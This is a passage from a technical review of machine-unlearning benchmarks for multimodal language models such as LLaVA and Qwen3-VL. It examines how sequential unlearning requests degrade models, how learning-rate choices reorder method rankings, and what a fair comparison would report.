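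| Refusal training | Forget quality | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.69 | 0.70 |
| | Retained plants | 0.51 | 0.45 | 0.37 | 0.27 |

Li, Chi and colleagues describe the decline in forget quality as cumulative degradation. The decline doesn't show that the model regained its knowledge of the animals. In their example, LLaVA declined to name a film's director after one round of gradient difference and wrote repetitive nonsense after three. Such nonsense scores zero, as does everything else a model in that state writes.

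The first unlearning request had already done most of the harm to the most closely related knowledge. Scores on the plants should have started close to 1 but were 0.12 and 0.14, while scores on TruthfulQA, the general test, were still normal. TruthfulQA showed the damage only after the second request. With refusal training, the model instead kept its language ability but refused more and more questions about things it should have remembered, which partly explains its rising forget quality.

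On Qwen3-VL-4B, Li, Chi and colleagues also measured how the first request affected the retain sets of later ones. After gradient difference, the score on plants fell from 0.95 to 0.32, cartoons from 0.97 to 0.72, films from 0.94 to 0.75 and television series from 0.98 to 0.83. The score on plants fell most even though they were the only retained class that the method trained on. The wording of the questions may explain this, since the benchmark has questions on whether both animals and plants are "native to a specific region or found globally". Lowering the probability of answers to this question about elephants could easily lower it for onions too.

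### Does the link between pictures and text break?

Li, Chi and colleagues argue that sequential unlearning is harder in multimodal models because it damages alignment, the match between the vectors for pictures and those for text. As evidence, they report that scores still collapsed over the four requests when they froze either the language model or the vision components and unlearned with the other part. They also found that the distance between the average picture vector and the average text vector in Qwen3-VL-4B grew by between 5% and 9% on the four sets of entities after unlearning.

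Neither result establishes the cause. Damaging the language model or the vision components makes answers worse whether or not alignment matters. A 5 to 9% change in distance is hard to interpret without a model that kept its abilities for comparison. The strongest evidence against the alignment explanation is the score of zero on TruthfulQA. That benchmark has no pictures, so poor alignment can't account for the score, and the language model itself must have broken. Li, Chi and colleagues also cite earlier work that found unlearning methods handle repeated requests badly in text-only models. Loss of alignment may add to the damage in multimodal models, but damage to the language model itself explains much of it.

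Their own method, LUMoE, avoids this degradation by leaving the original weights unchanged. For each request, it trains a small add-on that makes the model refuse, and it uses a second multimodal model to determine whether each question should activate an add-on. On LLaVA-7B, forget quality stayed between 0.95 and 1.00 and the retained score between 0.88 and 0.94 through all four requests. Like Chen and colleagues' SGPE, LUMoE is designed to suppress knowledge rather than erase it, since the original model remains intact.

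It also means that side effects come from the second model's mistakes. When two smaller open models were each used to make the decision, the retained score for the second request fell from 0.88 to 0.64 with one and 0.73 with the other, while the other three requests were unaffected. The second request asks the model to forget *Tom and Jerry* and *Dragon Ball* but keep twelve other cartoons, so its retain set is unusually close to what the model must forget.

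## Do the rankings of methods survive a change of settings?

Researchers who compare unlearning methods must choose settings for each one. The most important is usually the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the model's weights. Chew and colleagues checked how settings were chosen in eight earlier benchmarks, looking at the released code where a paper didn't list them. Five (MMUBench, MLLMU-Bench, CLEAR, UMU-Bench and OFFSIDE) use the same settings for every method. FIUBench and PEBench tune each method separately, and the PULSE paper lists no settings.

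Huo and colleagues compared MMUnlearner with four standard methods under shared settings for the sake of fairness, but the same learning rate can produce very different amounts of unlearning in different methods. Gradient ascent keeps making the correct answers less likely for as long as training continues, while refusal training changes the model little once it has learned to refuse. Ma and colleagues, who tuned each method separately for FIUBench, used a learning rate of 0.00002 for gradient ascent and 0.0003 for refusal training, 15 times higher.

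### When the learning rate picks the winner

Chew and colleagues applied KL minimisation and RMU to LLaVA-1.5-7B with the same settings for both, and scored each method by its average on the retain set minus its average on the forget set. At a learning rate of 0.00001, RMU scored clearly higher and KL minimisation seemed to have no effect. At 0.00005, KL minimisation scored much higher, so testing only one of these rates could have put either method first.

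The effect of refusal training on the fruit concepts in Qwen3-VL-8B depended on the learning rate. At three of the four rates tested, after eight epochs the model could still fill in blanks about the fruits it was meant to forget as well as before training. Only the highest rate, 0.0002, made it forget.

In CLEAR, Dontsov and colleagues used the same settings for every method. SCRUB barely changed the forget metric, and RMU reduced the retain metric to 0.00. In GEMMU, which searched for settings separately for each method, SCRUB and RMU both nearly eliminated correct answers to picture questions about the forgotten concepts on Qwen3-VL-8B. RMU's average score on the concepts to keep fell only from 71.5 to 69.4. The two benchmarks also use different models and data, so tuning may not explain all of the difference in results.

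On CLEAR, Huo and colleagues found that minor changes to the settings could reduce a model's score to 0% on both multiple-choice and written questions. With the settings they chose, gradient ascent on LLaVA lowered accuracy on retained picture questions only from 54.0% to 52.4%, whereas in Dontsov and colleagues' main results it destroyed the retained knowledge completely. Multiple-choice accuracy may not capture all of the damage. In one of Huo and colleagues' examples, after gradient ascent, a model captioned pictures by repeating the word "thought".

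Results for gradient difference vary just as widely. The table shows the percentage of questions that LLaVA-1.5-7B answered correctly before and after unlearning. The IDUnlearn-Bench figures cover questions by name, face and fingerprint, and the others cover picture questions.

| Benchmark | Learning rate | Epochs | Forget set | Retain set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDUnlearn-Bench | 0.00002 | 1 | 98.6 → 98.6 | 99.7 → 99.7 |
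| MLLMU-Bench, run by Huo and colleagues | 0.00002 | 2 | 45.8 → 40.0 | 45.2 → 44.3 |
| CLEAR, run by Huo and colleagues | 0.00002 | 2 | 63.3 → 47.3 | 54.0 → 43.4 |
| GEMMU, Chew and colleagues | 0.00005 | Best of 8 | 74.9 → 4.3 | 72.3 → 48.5 |

The rows differ in data as well as settings. Still, gradient difference appears to do nothing in the first row and to be a powerful method with serious side effects in the last.

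### How GEMMU searches for settings

To avoid this problem, Chew and colleagues searched for the best settings for each of nine methods. They gave every candidate a score:

$$\text{selection score} = \text{mean retain score} - \text{mean forget score}$$

Each mean covers six results on a scale of 0 to 100: multiple choice, fill-in-the-blank and ROUGE-L, each by picture and by name. The scores come only from the examples used for unlearning. For each candidate, Chew and colleagues take the best score from eight epochs on each of the four groups of real concepts and average the four scores. They keep the candidate with the highest average.

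On each model, six of the eight learning rates chosen by the search are at the edge of the range tried, so a better value may lie outside it. KL minimisation on Qwen3-VL is the clearest case. The search chose the highest rate tried, 0.00002, and at that rate the model forgot almost nothing. On LLaVA the range went up to 0.00005, the rate at which KL minimisation beat RMU. KL minimisation may therefore rank seventh on Qwen3-VL mainly because higher rates were not tried.

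The search also tried more settings for some methods than for others. It tested four learning rates for gradient ascent, RMU, SCRUB and NPO, plus three values of an extra setting for the last three. It tried those values at a learning rate of 0.00001, although the rate chosen for SCRUB was ten times higher. All runs used one random seed.

### A new order, and why it differs

Chew and colleagues conclude that gradient difference and SCRUB, which are among the oldest and simplest methods, are the two strongest. Gradient difference came first on LLaVA and second on Qwen3-VL. SCRUB came first on Qwen3-VL but fourth on LLaVA. Refusal training came second on LLaVA and third on Qwen3-VL, so its average rank equals SCRUB's.

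MANU came sixth and fifth. Liu and colleagues, who introduced it, had reported that it was consistently best or second-best on MLLMU-Bench against rivals that included gradient difference. On IDUnlearn-Bench, MANU left recall of the forgotten attributes unchanged at 98.57% on five of six base models. *What Does It Mean to Forget a Person?* concludes that knowledge of a person is spread over many neurons. Pruning too few neurons would also leave recall unchanged, but the paper doesn't state what share was pruned.

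Tuning can't be shown to have caused the reversal between MLLMU-Bench and GEMMU, because GEMMU also uses different knowledge, held-out examples and a different summary score. Part of the reversal comes from different priorities. Liu and colleagues grant that gradient-ascent methods sometimes forget more than MANU, but count their damage to other knowledge heavily against them. GEMMU's ranking weights a point of forgetting and a point of retained knowledge equally.

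### Testing GEMMU's own ranking

Chew and colleagues rank the methods by the same difference, calculated on held-out examples. Any gain on the retain set raises the score, even above the original model's level. After gradient difference, LLaVA's ROUGE-L on picture questions about the concepts to keep rose from 13.26 to 34.18, probably because the method trains on the retain set. Its multiple-choice accuracy on the same concepts fell from 72.29% to 48.49%. If chance accuracy is 25%, the model lost half of its accuracy above chance. Yet its average retain score rose from 56.8 to 62.6, which counts in the ranking as better retention than the original model's.

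Forget scores far below chance earn credit too, although they suggest that a model is avoiding the right answer.

The table below gives the scores calculated from the published results and a corrected version. The correction gives no credit for retain scores above the original model's or for multiple-choice forget scores below 25%.

| Method | LLaVA | LLaVA, corrected | Qwen3-VL | Qwen3-VL, corrected |
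|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient difference | 60.9 | 41.7 | 53.6 | 47.8 |
| SCRUB | 31.1 | 18.7 | 59.0 | 50.9 |
| Refusal training | 34.4 | 19.1 | 31.4 | 28.3 |
| KL minimisation | 34.0 | 32.4 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| RMU | 17.9 | 13.7 | 31.3 | 27.6 |
| MANU | 4.2 | 4.2 | 21.6 | 21.6 |
| LLMU | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.0 | 0.0 | −0.6 | −0.6 |
| NPO | −0.1 | −0.1 | −1.2 | −1.2 |
| Before unlearning | −3.8 | −3.8 | −1.5 | −1.5 |

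Correcting for the two flaws lowers gradient difference's score on LLaVA by 19 points, nearly a third, but the only change in the rankings is that refusal training and KL minimisation swap places on LLaVA. Gradient difference still ranks first there, so the flaws don't explain its position.

A method's ranking depends heavily on how much damage a developer will accept. If no retain score may fall more than ten points below the original, gradient difference fails on both Qwen3-VL and LLaVA. Refusal training fails on Qwen3-VL, where it cut multiple-choice accuracy on retained pictures from 86.69% to 53.84%. SCRUB passes on both models, though on LLaVA most of the facts it should remove can still be retrieved by name.

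Some methods are effectively tied. On Qwen3-VL, refusal training beats RMU by less than a tenth of a point, and another random seed could easily reverse their order. The bottom of the ranking is also odd, because a ruined model that got every question wrong would score 0, which is higher than the score of the model before unlearning and higher than NPO's score on both models.

### Other base models and other kinds of data

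In IDUnlearn-Bench, the effect of gradient ascent seems to depend on the base model. After gradient ascent was used to make it forget five people, LLaVA-1.5-7B still gave 97.62% of their attributes, so it had forgotten almost nothing. The 13B version gave 54.76%, but its score for the people it should remember fell to 66.45%. Llama-3.2-11B forgot nearly as much, giving 58.10%, and scored 90.48% for the people it should remember. Gradient difference more than halved recall on Qwen3-VL-2B but left it unchanged on LLaVA-1.5-7B.

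*What Does It Mean to Forget a Person?* concludes that rankings don't transfer between base models and that how selectively a method forgets depends on the model's architecture. But the experiment can't separate the effect of architecture from that of tuning, because each of these methods used a learning rate of 0.00002 and one epoch on all six models. The best learning rate can vary by model as well as by method. In GEMMU's search, the best rate for gradient difference was 0.00005 on LLaVA and 0.00001 on Qwen3-VL.

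The best version of MMUnlearner also varies by model. On LLaVA-1.5-7B, changing only the vision encoder worked best of the three versions, leaving 42.03% of attributes recoverable by any route. On LLaVA-1.5-13B, it worked worst, leaving 82.61% recoverable, while changing only the language model worked best, leaving 65.22%. These runs, too, all used the same learning rate.

Dontsov and colleagues report a correlation of 0.7 between the methods' ranks on text-only and multimodal unlearning, and 0.2 between visual-only and multimodal, where 1 would mean the same order. These figures are doubtful. The printed forget scores for the six methods in the published comparison give a correlation of about −0.3 between text-only and multimodal, and with only six methods even 0.7 could be chance. Individual cases are more convincing. For example, LLMU's retain metric was 0.51 in the multimodal test and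 0.03 in the text-only one, so it appears to preserve other knowledge in the first and destroy most of it in the second.

### When to stop

How unlearning methods compare depends on when each run stops, because unlearning has no natural end point. Ma and colleagues tracked LLaVA-Phi's scores during unlearning and found that with gradient ascent, gradient difference and KL minimisation, forgetting improved and utility fell as the steps went on, but at different rates. They stop early, based on the training loss, and advise developers to stop as soon as forgetting reaches an acceptable level.

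The main FIUBench results show each method at a single point on its trade-off curve between forgetting and utility. For LLaVA-Phi, gradient difference has an average utility of 61.6 and KL minimisation has 78.2. A separate plot in the same paper compares the methods at equal utility, and which of these two is better depends on the level chosen. Gradient difference forgets the most when the model keeps 60% of its performance, and KL minimisation forgets the most at 80%, though it removes only about 60% of the private knowledge there.

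The size of the forget set may affect results partly by changing the number of weight updates. Ma and colleagues found that none of the methods could easily make the model forget 1% of the people, which they attribute to the difficulty of forgetting a very small amount of knowledge. With 10%, the methods based on gradient ascent made the model forget everything, but utility fell to around 20%. However, 1% of the people means 80 questions and 10% means 800. The published settings imply one weight update per 128 questions, so eight epochs would give about five updates for the 1% set and 50 for the 10% set. The small set may have been hard to forget only because training was so short.

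### What a fair comparison would report

To compare methods fairly, researchers would publish each method's full curve of forgetting against utility and state how they chose the point reported in the main table. With invented people, they could stop unlearning when the forget-set score reaches the reference model's, then compare how much utility each method has kept. For real concepts, they could fix an acceptable loss, such as five points on the retain set, and compare how much each method forgets within that limit.

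Each method would get the same number of tuning attempts on each base model, and researchers would widen the range of settings whenever the best value fell at its edge. They would choose settings on examples used neither for unlearning nor for the final test, as Chew and colleagues recommend for benchmarks with more pictures than theirs. Repeating the runs with several random seeds would show which differences are too small to distinguish from random variation.

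The model before unlearning also belongs in the ranking. Including it in GEMMU would have shown that gradient ascent and NPO barely beat it, even after tuning.
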